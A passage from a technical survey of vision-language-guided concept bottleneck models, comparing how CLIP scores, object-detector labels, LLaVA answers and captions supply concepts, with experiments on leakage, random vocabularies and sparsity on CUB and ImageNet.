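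Both methods have to run CLIP's image encoder on every new photograph, though they encode the phrases only once. More seriously, a similarity score doesn't estimate whether the concept is present, so a user who sees stripes that the model has missed doesn't know whether to raise the score to 0.25, 0.3 or 1. Anything else that affects the score also directly affects the label predictor's input.

### Training a model to reproduce CLIP's scores

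Label-free CBM uses CLIP only during training, so developers can build it on any image network. CLIP scores every training image $x_i$ against every phrase $t_j$, which gives a table with entries $P_{i,j} = E_I(x_i) \cdot E_T(t_j)$. The model then learns a matrix $W_c$ that turns the network's features $f(x)$ into concept scores $W_c f(x)$.

Let $q_j$ be the list of the model's scores for concept $j$ over all the training images, and let $P_{:,j}$ be CLIP's list for the same concept. Oikarinen and colleagues train $W_c$ to maximise the sum, over all concepts, of

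$$\text{sim}(t_j, q_j) = \frac{\bar{q}_j^{\,3} \cdot \bar{P}_{:,j}^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar{q}_j^{\,3} \rVert_2 \, \lVert \bar{P}_{:,j}^{\,3} \rVert_2}$$

The bar means subtracting the list's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and the cube applies to each entry separately. Without the cubes, this would be the ordinary correlation between the two lists. Cubing turns an entry two standard deviations above the mean into 8 and an entry half a standard deviation above it into 0.125, so training concentrates on the images that match the phrase unusually well or badly.

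Oikarinen and colleagues tested this measure by using it to pick the best class name for each output unit of an ImageNet classifier, where the right name is already known. On average across four image collections, it picked the right name 63.3% of the time, compared with 10.4% for ordinary cosine similarity. A third measure reached 76.8%, but it isn't differentiable, so the model can't be trained on it directly.

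The label predictor comes last. It is a linear layer with weights $W_F$ and constants $b_F$, trained on the finished concept scores $f_c(x)$ by minimising

$$\sum_i L_{ce}\big(W_F f_c(x_i) + b_F,\; y_i\big) + \lambda\Big[(1-\alpha)\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W_F\rVert_F + \alpha \lVert W_F\rVert_{1,1}\Big]$$

Here $L_{ce}$ is the cross-entropy loss, and the bracket is an elastic-net penalty. Its second norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes most weights to exactly zero. Oikarinen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99 and chose $\lambda$ to leave 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. On ImageNet, 34,550 of about 4.5 million weights were nonzero.

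People can trace individual errors because there are so few weights. The ImageNet model classified a strainer as a "poke bonnet", a type of hat, because the concept "a hat" had a score of 2.70. Setting that score to 0 changed the prediction to "strainer". In other cases the concept scores looked right and the weights caused the error. Oikarinen and colleagues changed 10 weights by hand, which corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong.

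The concept scores are standardised before they reach the label predictor, so a below-average score can also count as evidence. The explanation then lists the concept as absent, for example "NOT a red crest on the head". Srivastava and colleagues found that such absences made up 23.1% of the top-five contributions on CUB. A user can check such a claim, but it explains little because it is true of most birds.

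Training took between a few minutes and 20 hours on one graphics processor, and the trained model can process a new photograph without CLIP. But the model also learns CLIP's mistakes, and the filter for poorly learned concepts doesn't catch them. If CLIP gives strainers a high score for "a hat", a model that does the same passes the filter.

### Labelling concepts with an object detector

VLG-CBM replaces similarity scores with labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes a phrase and draws boxes around the parts of an image that match it. Each box comes with a confidence score. Srivastava and colleagues build the model in six steps:

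1. A language model lists visual concepts for each class, as in Label-free CBM.
2. For each training image, the detector searches for the concepts on the list of that image's own class.
3. The method discards every box with a confidence of 0.15 or less, and then every concept that has no boxes left in any image.
4. Each image gets a label of 1 for every concept that still has a box in it, and 0 for the rest of the vocabulary.
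5. The concept predictor learns these labels with a cross-entropy loss, scaled to compensate for the small share of 1s.
6. A sparse linear layer learns to predict the class from the finished concept scores.

In step 5, the method crops some training images to one randomly chosen box and labels only that box's concept as present. This is meant to tie the concept to its own region, but a crop around the wing may also show part of a striped chest, which is then labeled absent. Accuracy on CUB was 75.7% without crops and 75.5% when the method cropped 80% of the time, but it fell to 72.3% when the method always cropped.

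Searching only for a class's own concepts saves work and probably avoids many false detections, but it makes the concept labels depend on the class. Suppose the language model lists "striped chest" for the Savannah sparrow but not for the song sparrow. Every song sparrow then gets a 0 for "striped chest", even if its chest is clearly striped. To predict these labels, the concept predictor has to learn to tell the two species apart. The labels themselves contain information about the species, so a leakage measure that treats them as the concept's true values would not detect it.

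Raising the confidence filter's cut-off also did little to make the detector's labels more reliable. When Srivastava and colleagues compared these labels with CUB's human labels, about 72% of the concepts the detector reported were present (its precision), and it found 97% of the concepts that were present (its recall). Raising the cut-off from 0.10 to 0.20 left precision almost unchanged but lowered recall from 99% to 87%, because most of the detections it removed were correct.

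The detector runs only during training, so classifying a new photograph takes no more computation than with Label-free CBM. However, the finished model takes the whole photograph as input and may still use the background. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, which places birds from CUB on other backgrounds. VLG-CBM's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 69.8%, and an ordinary network's fell from 76.7% to 69.8%. They conclude that VLG-CBM generalises as well as the ordinary network. The boxes in the training data therefore gave VLG-CBM little or no extra protection against a change of background.

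### Asking whether a concept is present

The most direct approach is to show a multimodal model the image and ask whether each concept is present. Debole and colleagues used this as a simple baseline with LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures. For each training image, they recorded LLaVA's answer for each concept as 1 (present) or 0 (absent). They then trained an ordinary CBM on these answers as if they were human labels.

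Asking LLaVA about every concept in every image takes much more computation than computing similarities with CLIP. For CUB, CLIP has to encode about 5,900 images and 112 phrases once each, whereas LLaVA has to answer more than 660,000 questions. Once trained, the CBM doesn't need LLaVA for new photographs. Developers could replace the CBM's concept predictor with LLaVA, but every prediction would then require 112 answers.

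A yes/no answer has a clear meaning, unlike a similarity of 0.26, and a person can check it against the photograph. But it discards differences of degree, such as whether stripes are faint or bold. The CBM trained on the answers still produces graded scores, which can leak information in the same ways as scores trained on human labels. The answers can also be wrong, since vision-language models sometimes describe things that aren't in the image. Debole and colleagues warn that the answers can be logically inconsistent too. When each concept gets a separate question, the model can answer "yes" to both "entirely brown wings" and "entirely black wings".

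Some methods use a written description of an image to decide which concepts it shows. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) suggests this for image networks that have no matching text encoder. A language model reads captions of several images and decides which of them contain the concept, and a concept activation vector is then computed from these examples. But captions leave things out, so an image may show stripes that its caption doesn't mention. In *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models*, a VLM describes the visual concepts in the image, and a small program extracts the concept values from the description and predicts the label. This VLM is fine-tuned for the task, sometimes with reinforcement learning as well, so it needs training examples that aren't needed when simply asking a VLM about the concepts.

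### One photograph scored in three ways

Suppose a photograph shows a Savannah sparrow from behind, so its streaked back, brown wings and yellow eyebrow are visible but its chest is not. The vocabulary has three concepts: "striped chest" and "yellow eyebrow", which GPT-3 suggested for the Savannah sparrow, and "brown wings", which it suggested only for the house wren. The numbers in this example are made up.

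| Concept | Visible? | CLIP similarity | Detector confidence | Detector label | LLaVA's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped chest | no | 0.26 | 0.22 | 1 | no |
| yellow eyebrow | yes | 0.24 | 0.31 | 1 | yes |
| brown wings | yes | 0.27 | no search | 0 | yes |

LaBo uses the similarities as they are. If the weights for the Savannah sparrow are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, its total is 0.234 + 0.192 + 0.081, or 0.507. The house wren has the remaining weights, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so its total is 0.263. The model correctly predicts "Savannah sparrow", but the largest contribution to the sparrow's total comes from a chest that the photograph doesn't show.

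VLG-CBM uses the photograph as a training example. The detector drew a box around the streaked back and matched it to "striped chest" with a confidence of 0.22, above the cut-off. It didn't search for "brown wings" because that phrase isn't on the Savannah sparrow's list. If the concept predictor gives the three concepts probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, their losses are 0.36, 0.22 and 0.92. The largest penalty is for the brown wings, which the predictor correctly detected.

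LLaVA's answers match the photograph in this example. With the same three probabilities, the losses are 1.20, 0.22 and 0.51, so training would mainly lower the score for the hidden chest. A less accurate model might recognise the species and answer "yes" to the stripes because Savannah sparrows have them.

Label-free CBM is trained to match the pattern of CLIP's scores across the whole dataset, so its training can't be traced through a single photograph in this way. If CLIP tends to give high "striped chest" scores to Savannah sparrows seen from behind, the model will learn to do the same.

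### CLIP's scores for concepts that aren't visible

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether CLIP makes this kind of error on real photographs. They chose a concept that strongly belongs to one class and not to another, and compared CLIP's scores for it on three groups of images: images of the first class that show the concept, images of the first class that don't, and images of the second class. They repeated the random sampling 10 times for each combination of classes and concept. Besides CUB and ImageNet, they used MonumAI, a collection of monument photographs labelled by architectural style, with concepts such as arches and columns.

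| Dataset | First class, concept visible | First class, concept not visible | Second class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is the share of cases in which the images without the concept scored higher than the images with it. Random scores would give 50%. CLIP's score for a bird part differs clearly between species that have the part and species that don't, but within a species it is almost unrelated to whether the part is visible in the image.

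The scores for single images also separated images with the concept from images of the same class without it at close to chance level. The AUC was 0.550 on MonumAI, 0.495 on ImageNet and 0.485 on CUB, where 0.5 is chance. A cut-off low enough to detect most of the visible concepts would therefore also report most of the hidden ones, and a higher cut-off would reject both.

Part of the effect may come from the framing of the photographs. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that the images without the concept include many more close-ups, which tends to raise their scores. The test also covers only concepts that are parts of an object, and CLIP might do better with colours or materials. Still, CUB models use bird parts as concepts, and these results explain how such a model can be accurate without detecting them. A "wing" score that actually measures how much the image resembles a winged species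 is very helpful for predicting the species, but it fails the no-mixing condition because it responds to the rest of the bird.

### CHILI's correction and its results

Kazmierczak and colleagues propose a correction called CHILI, which tries to separate the part of CLIP's score that comes from the object itself from the part that comes from its context. It relies on the way CLIP's image encoder is built. The encoder cuts the image into patches and processes them in layers, and each layer has several attention heads that gather information from the patches. The heads' outputs are added together, so the score for an image $I$ and a text $T$ can be split up as

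$$S(I,T) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} A_{i,l,h}(T) + \epsilon$$

where $A_{i,l,h}(T)$ is the contribution from patch $i$ through head $h$ in layer $l$, and $\epsilon$ collects the contributions that don't come from attention heads. For each head, the contributions form a map of the image.

CHILI first smooths each map with a median filter $f_m$. This removes isolated extreme values, which tend to hold information about the whole image instead of their own location. It then measures how well each head's map matches outlines of the concepts in a set of training images. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the map's above-average region shares with the outline divided by the total area that the two cover. Each head gets the weight

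$$w_{l,h} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{IoU}}\big]$$

With $\alpha = 2$, for example, a constant overlap of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.63, and a constant overlap of 0.1 gives 0.18. The object part of the map is $w_{l,h}\, f_m(A_{l,h})$, and the context part is $(1 - w_{l,h})\, f_m(A_{l,h})$. The corrected concept score is the sum of the object parts over all patches, heads and layers.

The table compares the corrected score with CLIP's original one. For each score, the first column is the AUC for detecting whether the concept is visible within a class, and the second is the accuracy of a CBM that uses the score.

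| Dataset | AUC, CLIP | CBM accuracy, CLIP | AUC, CHILI | CBM accuracy, CHILI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 0.550 | 74.7% | 0.587 | 74.3% |
| ImageNet | 0.495 | 73.6% | 0.596 | 72.8% |
| CUB | 0.485 | 65.1% | 0.533 | 64.9% |

CHILI improved detection on all three datasets, but the corrected score is still a poor detector. On CUB, it is barely better than chance and no better than locate-then-correct, an earlier method that reached 0.532. CHILI's maps also located concepts slightly better, with their average overlap with the concepts' true outlines on ImageNet rising from 46.2% to 47.7%.

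The gains may be modest partly because each head has a single weight for all concepts and all patches. If a head usually responds to the object, its response to the background also stays in the "object" score. Kazmierczak and colleagues themselves point to their assumption that each head has one role and the effects of earlier layers on later ones, which the split ignores.

CHILI needs no further training of CLIP, but it needs outlines of concepts in the training images. Drawing these takes people longer than giving the yes/no labels that CLIP was supposed to make unnecessary. The small loss of accuracy is encouraging, though Kazmierczak and colleagues didn't measure whether the resulting CBM's explanations were more often true. At an AUC of 0.533 on CUB, many explanations would still cite parts that aren't visible.

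### Captions in place of concept scores

Modern CBMs depend on CLIP to connect images with concepts, as Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2026) point out in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, so its errors have wide effects. One way to avoid CLIP is to describe the image in ordinary sentences and predict the label from the text alone. Udo and Koshinaka (2024) did this for photographs of disasters in *Reading Is Believing*. Their image captioner and language model together were more accurate than the standard image classifiers they tested, and combining the two approaches was more accurate still.

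*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea into a general method called CaBM. For each image, the multimodal model Qwen3-VL generates five captions from a prompt with a checklist of attributes such as colour, shape and texture. The captions vary because each is generated with a different amount of randomness. For ImageNet, a larger version of Qwen3-VL generates three captions per image. A filter replaces class names and broader group names with a neutral phrase such as "the object". RoBERTa, a small language model, then scores every class for each caption, and CaBM predicts the class with the highest average score.

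CaBM has no concept list until after training. To find its concepts, Cagliyan and colleagues take correctly classified training images and look for phrases that affect the class score. They hide each candidate phrase $w$ from the classifier and measure the drop:

$$\Delta(w) = \max\big(0,\; z_y(\text{caption}) - z_y(\text{caption without } w)\big)$$

If hiding the phrase "yellow stripe above the eye" in a caption lowers the score for "Savannah sparrow" from 4.0 to 2.5, that phrase's importance is 1.5. The method then groups similar phrases into one concept and adds their importances. It can underrate a feature that a caption mentions twice, because hiding one mention leaves the other.

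CaBM correctly identified 76.9% of the birds in CUB and 73.9% of the images in ImageNet. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flowers it reached 84.2%, while every other concept model with a reported result scored above 94%. Perhaps the differences between similar flowers are hard to put into words, or a small captioning model doesn't detect them. CaBM also takes a lot of computation to run, because a model with billions of parameters has to generate several captions for every new photograph.

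Cagliyan and colleagues call CaBM "leakage-free" by construction, because the classifier never receives the pixels and can't influence how the captions are written. This rules out the leakage that joint training causes, but not the kind that Mahinpei and colleagues found in concept predictors that had never been trained on the label. Five captions can hold a great deal of information, including in their choice of words. A captioning model that recognises a Savannah sparrow may also describe the striped chest typical of the species, even when the chest is hidden. Removing the name "Savannah sparrow" from the caption leaves that description in place. Cagliyan and colleagues don't measure how often this happens.

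Its test of interventions doesn't settle the matter either. For the 20 most often misclassified species in CUB, Cagliyan and colleagues added the top-ranked concept of the correct species to each caption, and accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. This confirms that the classifier responds to these phrases. But they had to know the correct species to choose the phrase, and they added it whether or not the photograph showed it, whereas a user correcting a caption can add only what is visible.

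Automated judges rate CaBM's explanations highly. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) used five multimodal models to rate explanations from 1 to 9, and converted the totals to a score between 0 and 1. On CUB, CaBM scored 0.71, VLG-CBM 0.59 and Label-free CBM 0.49, although the three models' accuracies were within three percentage points of one another. In a separate study with people, the judges' preferences matched 70.7% of the clear human preferences, where chance is 50%.

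That study didn't include CaBM, so the evidence for CaBM's lead comes only from the automated judges. Two of the five judges are Qwen models, as is the model that generates CaBM's captions, and three of the benchmark's researchers also worked on CaBM. The judges receive only the image, the true and predicted classes, and the listed concepts with their weights. They can detect that a concept doesn't fit the image, but not whether the evaluated model's prediction depended on it.

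## Why random words can work as well as meaningful concepts

CLIP's scores for a bird part barely depend on whether the photograph shows that part, yet CBMs built on those scores classify birds well. One reason is that the scores also reflect the species. Another reason, which isn't specific to birds, is that many CBMs compute both the concept scores and the label with linear functions. With enough concepts, the label predictor can then recover the image's original features from the scores, whatever the concepts are called. Researchers have replaced whole vocabularies with random words and lost almost no accuracy.

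### How two linear steps become one

Let $h$ be the list of $d$ features that an image network produces for a photograph. Label-free CBM, Post-hoc CBM and VLG-CBM all compute their $k$ concept scores as $W_c h$, where each row of the matrix $W_c$ belongs to one concept. The label predictor then multiplies the scores by its own weights, $W_f$. Leaving out constants, the output is

$$W_f (W_c h) = (W_f W_c)\, h$$

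Since $W_f W_c$ is a single matrix, the whole model is a linear classifier on the features. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem. Neither training the two steps one after the other nor standardising the scores in between prevents it.

The collapse doesn't by itself make the concepts irrelevant, because $W_c$ may limit which linear classifiers the model can express. That limit disappears if $W_c$ has full column rank, which means that two different lists of features never produce the same scores. This takes at least as many concepts as features. A matrix $W_c^+$ then exists that undoes $W_c$, and the label predictor can copy any linear classifier $W$ by choosing

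$$W_f = W W_c^+, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad W_f W_c h = W W_c^+ W_c h = W h$$

None of this depends on what the rows of $W_c$ represent. If $k \ge d$, a $W_c$ filled with random draws from a normal distribution has full column rank with probability 1.

Linearity makes the model's behaviour independent of the concept set, as Tapli and colleagues say, but only if $W_c$ has full column rank and the label predictor is free to use any weights.

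### An example with two features

Suppose the network produces two features, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the best linear classifier computes $2h_1 - h_2$, where a positive result means Savannah sparrow and a negative one means song sparrow. The vocabulary has two words from Roman law, "emperors" and "magistrate", and their rows in $W_c$ are arbitrarily set to (1, 2) and (1, 1).

| Photograph | Features | $2h_1 - h_2$ | "emperors" ($h_1 + 2h_2$) | "magistrate" ($h_1 + h_2$) | 5 × "magistrate" − 3 × "emperors" |
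|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah sparrow | (3, 1) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| song sparrow | (−1, 3) | −5 | 5 | 2 | −5 |

The third and last columns agree for these two birds and for every other photograph. The explanation for the first bird would be that "magistrate" contributed +20 and "emperors" −15. If the concepts were "striped chest" and "yellow eyebrow" instead, the label predictor would need different weights, but it could still give the same answers, as long as the two rows pointed in different directions.

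With too few concepts, the copy fails. "Emperors" alone has a score of 5 for both birds, so no weight can separate them.

A sparse $W_f$ causes a similar problem even when the vocabulary is large enough. If the label predictor is limited to one concept, it can use "magistrate" with a cut-off of 3, which classifies both birds correctly. But it would misclassify a song sparrow with features (0, 5) as a Savannah, because "magistrate" scores 5 for that bird, while the original classifier gives −5.

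### How many random concepts it takes

Srivastava and colleagues proved how the error shrinks as random concepts are added. They fill $W_c$ with random numbers, leave it untrained and ask how well a linear label predictor can copy a classifier with weights $w$. The average squared difference between the original score and the best copy satisfies

$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad E(k) = 0 \quad \text{for } k \ge d$$

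where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary most. The proof works because $k$ random concepts let the label predictor build only those weights that lie in a random $k$-dimensional slice of the feature space. On average, the slice contains a share $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$, and the model loses the rest. With 512 features and 384 random concepts, the bound is a quarter of its value with no concepts at all.

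Real networks often need fewer concepts than this bound, which assumes that the features vary in every direction. The features may instead lie close to a much smaller subspace. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) shows that if the features lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace, $m$ random concepts are enough to reconstruct them exactly. In the sparrow example, suppose every photograph's features lay on the straight line through the two birds. "Magistrate" alone would be enough, because 5 × "magistrate" − 15 equals the original score everywhere on that line.

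### Experiments with nonsense vocabularies

The experiments came before the proofs. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used CLIP similarities as concept scores and compared phrases from GPT-3 with nonsense phrases of one to five random English words. The comparison covered eight datasets, four of which appear here. The last is a subset of ImageNet with 397 kinds of animal.

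| Dataset | 4 nonsense phrases | 4 GPT-3 phrases | 512 nonsense phrases | 512 GPT-3 phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2.4% | 13.0% | 64.8% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.2% | 16.1% | 77.4% | 77.6% |
| Stanford Cars | 5.1% | 13.4% | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet animals | 3.8% | 8.8% | 75.1% | 75.8% |

GPT-3's knowledge made a large difference with four phrases but almost none with 512. On a dataset of food photographs, the random words performed slightly better.

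Yan and colleagues conjectured that random words work because their CLIP vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, and so together preserve the whole image vector. They also tried similar phrases, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings". These did better than random words when there were few phrases and worse when there were many, which fits the conjecture. Right angles aren't strictly necessary, though. The vectors (1, 2) and (1, 1) are only 18 degrees apart, yet together they preserve all the information in a two-dimensional vector. But when directions are nearly parallel, the label predictor needs large weights to tell them apart, which amplify noise.

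They responded by searching for a much smaller vocabulary. The method learns a few directions that separate the classes well, then replaces each with the closest GPT-3 phrase. With 32 phrases for all 200 bird species, it reached 60.3% accuracy on CUB. The choice of words affects accuracy more in a vocabulary this small, but the search still optimises the directions, not the descriptions. One of the 32 phrases was "Broad tail that is shorter than other pelican species".

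Tapli and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet-100 with the two irrelevant vocabularies from their goodness-of-concepts experiments. Linear CBMs were more than 85% accurate with both random strings such as "gsankm" and the Roman law words. One explanation listed "jurisprudentes", "fifth" and "record". A linear CBM with relevant concepts reached 87.96%, and a linear classifier on the features directly reached 91.30%. The 2,500 random strings outnumbered the 2,048 features of ResNet-50, the image network in this experiment, so the vocabulary was large enough for the label predictor to classify images without relying on the words' meanings.

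### Making the concept predictor non-linear

Tapli and colleagues' remedy is to put a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, between two linear layers of the concept predictor:

$$\hat{c} = W_2\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h)$$

They train this network to reproduce a VLM's similarity scores and then fit a linear label predictor to its output. With the ReLU, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 by roughly 25 percentage points, and accuracy varied more over ten training runs. The model with relevant concepts was about 85% accurate in this comparison, so the one with random strings was still about 60% accurate, compared with 1% for guessing.

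The ReLU also lowers accuracy with relevant concepts, from 87.96% to 82.27%. To recover some of this loss, Tapli and colleagues use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a more accurate one. The teacher here is the linear classifier on the features. If $z$ is the teacher's list of class scores and $\hat{y}$ is the CBM's, the usual form of the added loss is

$$\beta\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(\hat{y}/T)\big)$$

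The temperature $T$ flattens the probabilities, so the CBM also learns which wrong classes the teacher scored highly. With $T = 1$, teacher scores of 4, 2 and 0 for three classes give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. With $T = 2$, the value used for ImageNet-100, they become 67%, 24% and 9%.

Distillation raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 82.27% to 85.47%, about a third of the way to the teacher's 91.30%. On Places365 it raised accuracy from 33.64% to 35.44%, only about an eighth of the way to the teacher's 47.33%.

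Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that distilled models still need testing for leakage. The teacher has no concepts, so its predictions can depend on anything in the features. Their method fixes the concept scores before distillation starts, so distillation can't add information to them. It can still train the label predictor to make better use of any leaked information the scores already contain.

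Their claim that the ReLU forces predictions to depend on the concepts is too strong. The concept predictor's last layer and the label predictor are still consecutive linear steps, so $W_f W_2$ collapses into one matrix, as $W_f W_c$ did. If $W_2$ has full column rank, the CBM can express any linear classifier on the hidden values $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h)$. Training helps by shaping these hidden values to predict the concept scores, which may discard information that doesn't serve that purpose.

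The ReLU need not discard any information, because one hidden unit can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ and another $\mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$, and their difference is exactly $a$. Schmalwasser and colleagues make a related point about reversible functions such as tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Applying tanh to random concept scores doesn't prevent exact recovery if the label predictor is flexible enough to undo it. A non-linear CBM therefore needs the comparison with random words as much as a linear one does.

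### Limiting each class to five concepts

Srivastava and colleagues restrict the label predictor instead. Their number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of nonzero weights per class,

$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{\lVert W_f \rVert_0}{C}$$

where $\lVert W_f \rVert_0$ counts the label predictor's nonzero weights and $C$ is the number of classes. They propose comparing models at an NEC of 5, which is few enough for a person to inspect every concept behind a decision. To reach that number, they start with a very strong sparsity penalty, lower it step by step until the model is close, and then delete the smallest weights.

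The table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5. The random model's concept layer is untrained and has no words attached. ResNet-18 is a smaller version of ResNet-50, and LaBo works only with CLIP.

| Dataset | Image network | Random | Label-free CBM | LaBo | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 78.7% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 44.8% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 24.3% | 59.7% |
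| CUB | CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 42.0% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | – | 73.2% |
| CUB | ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | – | 75.8% |

In most rows the random model is far behind, as Srivastava and colleagues intended. The exception is the last row, where the random model beat Label-free CBM by 15 points and came within seven points of VLG-CBM. This ResNet-18 had already learned to identify CUB's species, so its features probably separated the species well enough for a few random combinations of features to suffice. A low NEC therefore limits the accuracy of random concepts only if the features don't already separate the classes well.

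A low NEC also allows a short explanation to be complete. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class in several CUB models. This changed 49.2% of Label-free CBM's predictions and 81.4% of LaBo's, so a list of five concepts left out much of what those models relied on. The same deletion changed only 0.12% of predictions for VLG-CBM, which they had trained with an NEC of 5.

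Limiting NEC can also be too restrictive when there are few classes. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, point out that a model with three classes and an NEC of 5 can use at most 15 concepts. That may be too few for a varied class such as "pineapple", which includes both peeled fruit and plants in a field. They instead count how many concepts are needed to supply 95% of the total contribution to a class score, ignoring signs, and average this over images and classes. If five concepts contribute 4, 3, 2.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first three supply 96%, so the count is 3.

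### When the concept labels give away the class

De Santis and colleagues then replaced every phrase in VLG-CBM's CUB vocabulary with a meaningless one, such as "bird pizza", and ran VLG-CBM's own labelling procedure on these phrases. The model came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network while using only one or two concepts per prediction.

Limiting the number of concepts couldn't prevent this, because a single concept was enough to identify the species. VLG-CBM's detector searches for a phrase only in images of the classes the phrase is assigned to. If the phrase "bird pizza" is assigned to the song sparrow, it can get positive labels only on song sparrows, so the concept predictor learns to recognise that species. The 75.8% accuracy in the last row of the table is therefore poor evidence that VLG-CBM's phrases matter.

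When De Santis and colleagues searched for every phrase in every image, accuracy fell for both real and random phrases, and the real ones did slightly better when few concepts contributed. With five contributing concepts, accuracy was 69.1% for the real phrases, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary network. They estimate that this fairer procedure would take one graphics processor about 300 days for ImageNet.

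De Santis and colleagues' own model, M-CBM, extracts concepts from the network's features with a sparse autoencoder, then uses GPT-4.1, a multimodal OpenAI model, to name and label them. It reached 73.7% accuracy on CUB with five contributing concepts. Its real concepts beat random words when three to five concepts contributed, but with 10 or more, the two were about equally accurate. They accept that sparsity doesn't eliminate leakage, since random words still do much better than chance.

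### Interpreting a random-vocabulary test

A fair test replaces the vocabulary with the same number of random words and keeps the labelling procedure and the sparsity unchanged. If accuracy hardly changes, it doesn't depend on the choice of words, so it isn't evidence that the concepts are meaningful. The concepts may still be good. In the two-feature example, "striped chest" and "yellow eyebrow" could have had perfectly accurate scores and still been no better for classification than "emperors" and "magistrate".

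The same kind of check has exposed weak measures of faithfulness for concept explanations of ordinary networks. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja assigned random importances to the concepts in an explanation, and one existing measure still gave a perfect score because it reconstructs the network's features from the concepts without using the importances.

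If accuracy falls sharply with random words, the original vocabulary contributes something, but not necessarily the meanings people give its words. Swapping the names "striped chest" and "white throat" in a CBM that passes this test would change none of its predictions, so it would pass by the same margin with both concepts misnamed. A list of class names would probably pass easily too.

The test can also miss labelling errors. Schmalwasser and colleagues distinguish random errors, which can cancel out in training, from systematic ones, such as when a VLM labels every image of sky as containing clouds. A concept predictor trained on those labels learns a "clouds" score that responds to clear sky. That score would still give the label predictor more information about a photograph than the score for "gsankm" does.

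In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the true concepts, which are the human yes/no labels for each photograph. These classifiers identified the species with at most 37.5% accuracy, while published CBMs exceed 70%. The gap is large enough to require an explanation, although they don't treat 37.5% as a ceiling, because the labels are noisy and an image model can detect differences of degree that a yes or no leaves out.

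Much of the accuracy came from concept scores that used the whole photograph. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted each score to a small patch of the image, the accuracy a classifier could reach with the scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to what it could reach with the human labels. Even then, many scores relied on the wrong part of the bird. Scores named after the body, wings and tail responded to the head.

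## How concepts from vision-language models compare with expert labels

Swapping in random words tests whether a CBM's accuracy depends on its vocabulary, but not whether its concept scores are correct. Checking the scores requires comparing them with labels from people. Debole and colleagues made this comparison for several VLM-guided CBMs, first in a 2025 preprint and then in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026.

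### Five models with one vocabulary

Debole and colleagues compared a standard CBM trained on human labels with four VLM-guided models. LaBo and Label-free CBM use CLIP's similarity scores, and VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO's detections. The fourth is a simple baseline trained on yes/no answers from LLaVA-Phi3, a small version of LLaVA. They trained each model five times on each of three tasks: finding the red pill shape in Shapes3d, predicting gender in CelebA and naming the species in CUB.

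These methods usually get their vocabulary from a language model, so there are no true values to compare the scores with. Debole and colleagues instead gave every model the dataset's own attributes, turning entries such as "has_wing_color::white" into phrases such as "white wing". This gave each model 112 concepts on CUB. The three published VLM-guided models originally used between 370 and more than 2,000, which probably explains why their label accuracy is lower here than in their own papers.

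The paper calls the human labels "expert" annotations, although CUB's came from crowdworkers.

The models differ in more than their labels. On Shapes3d and CelebA, for example, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM use CLIP's image encoder, while the standard CBM and the LLaVA baseline use ResNet-18. The cleanest comparison is between the standard CBM and the LLaVA baseline, because they use the same image network and differ mainly in the source of their training labels.

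### Four measures of concept quality

The first requirement is concept accuracy. Debole and colleagues measure it with an area under a curve, averaged over the concepts, because a model that never predicts a rare concept would still score well on plain accuracy.

Their leakage measure, LEAK, asks how much better the predicted scores are at predicting the label than the true concept values. It sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, it trains two linear classifiers on the first $\ell$ concepts, one using the true values and the other the model's scores. It compares their F1 scores, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect:

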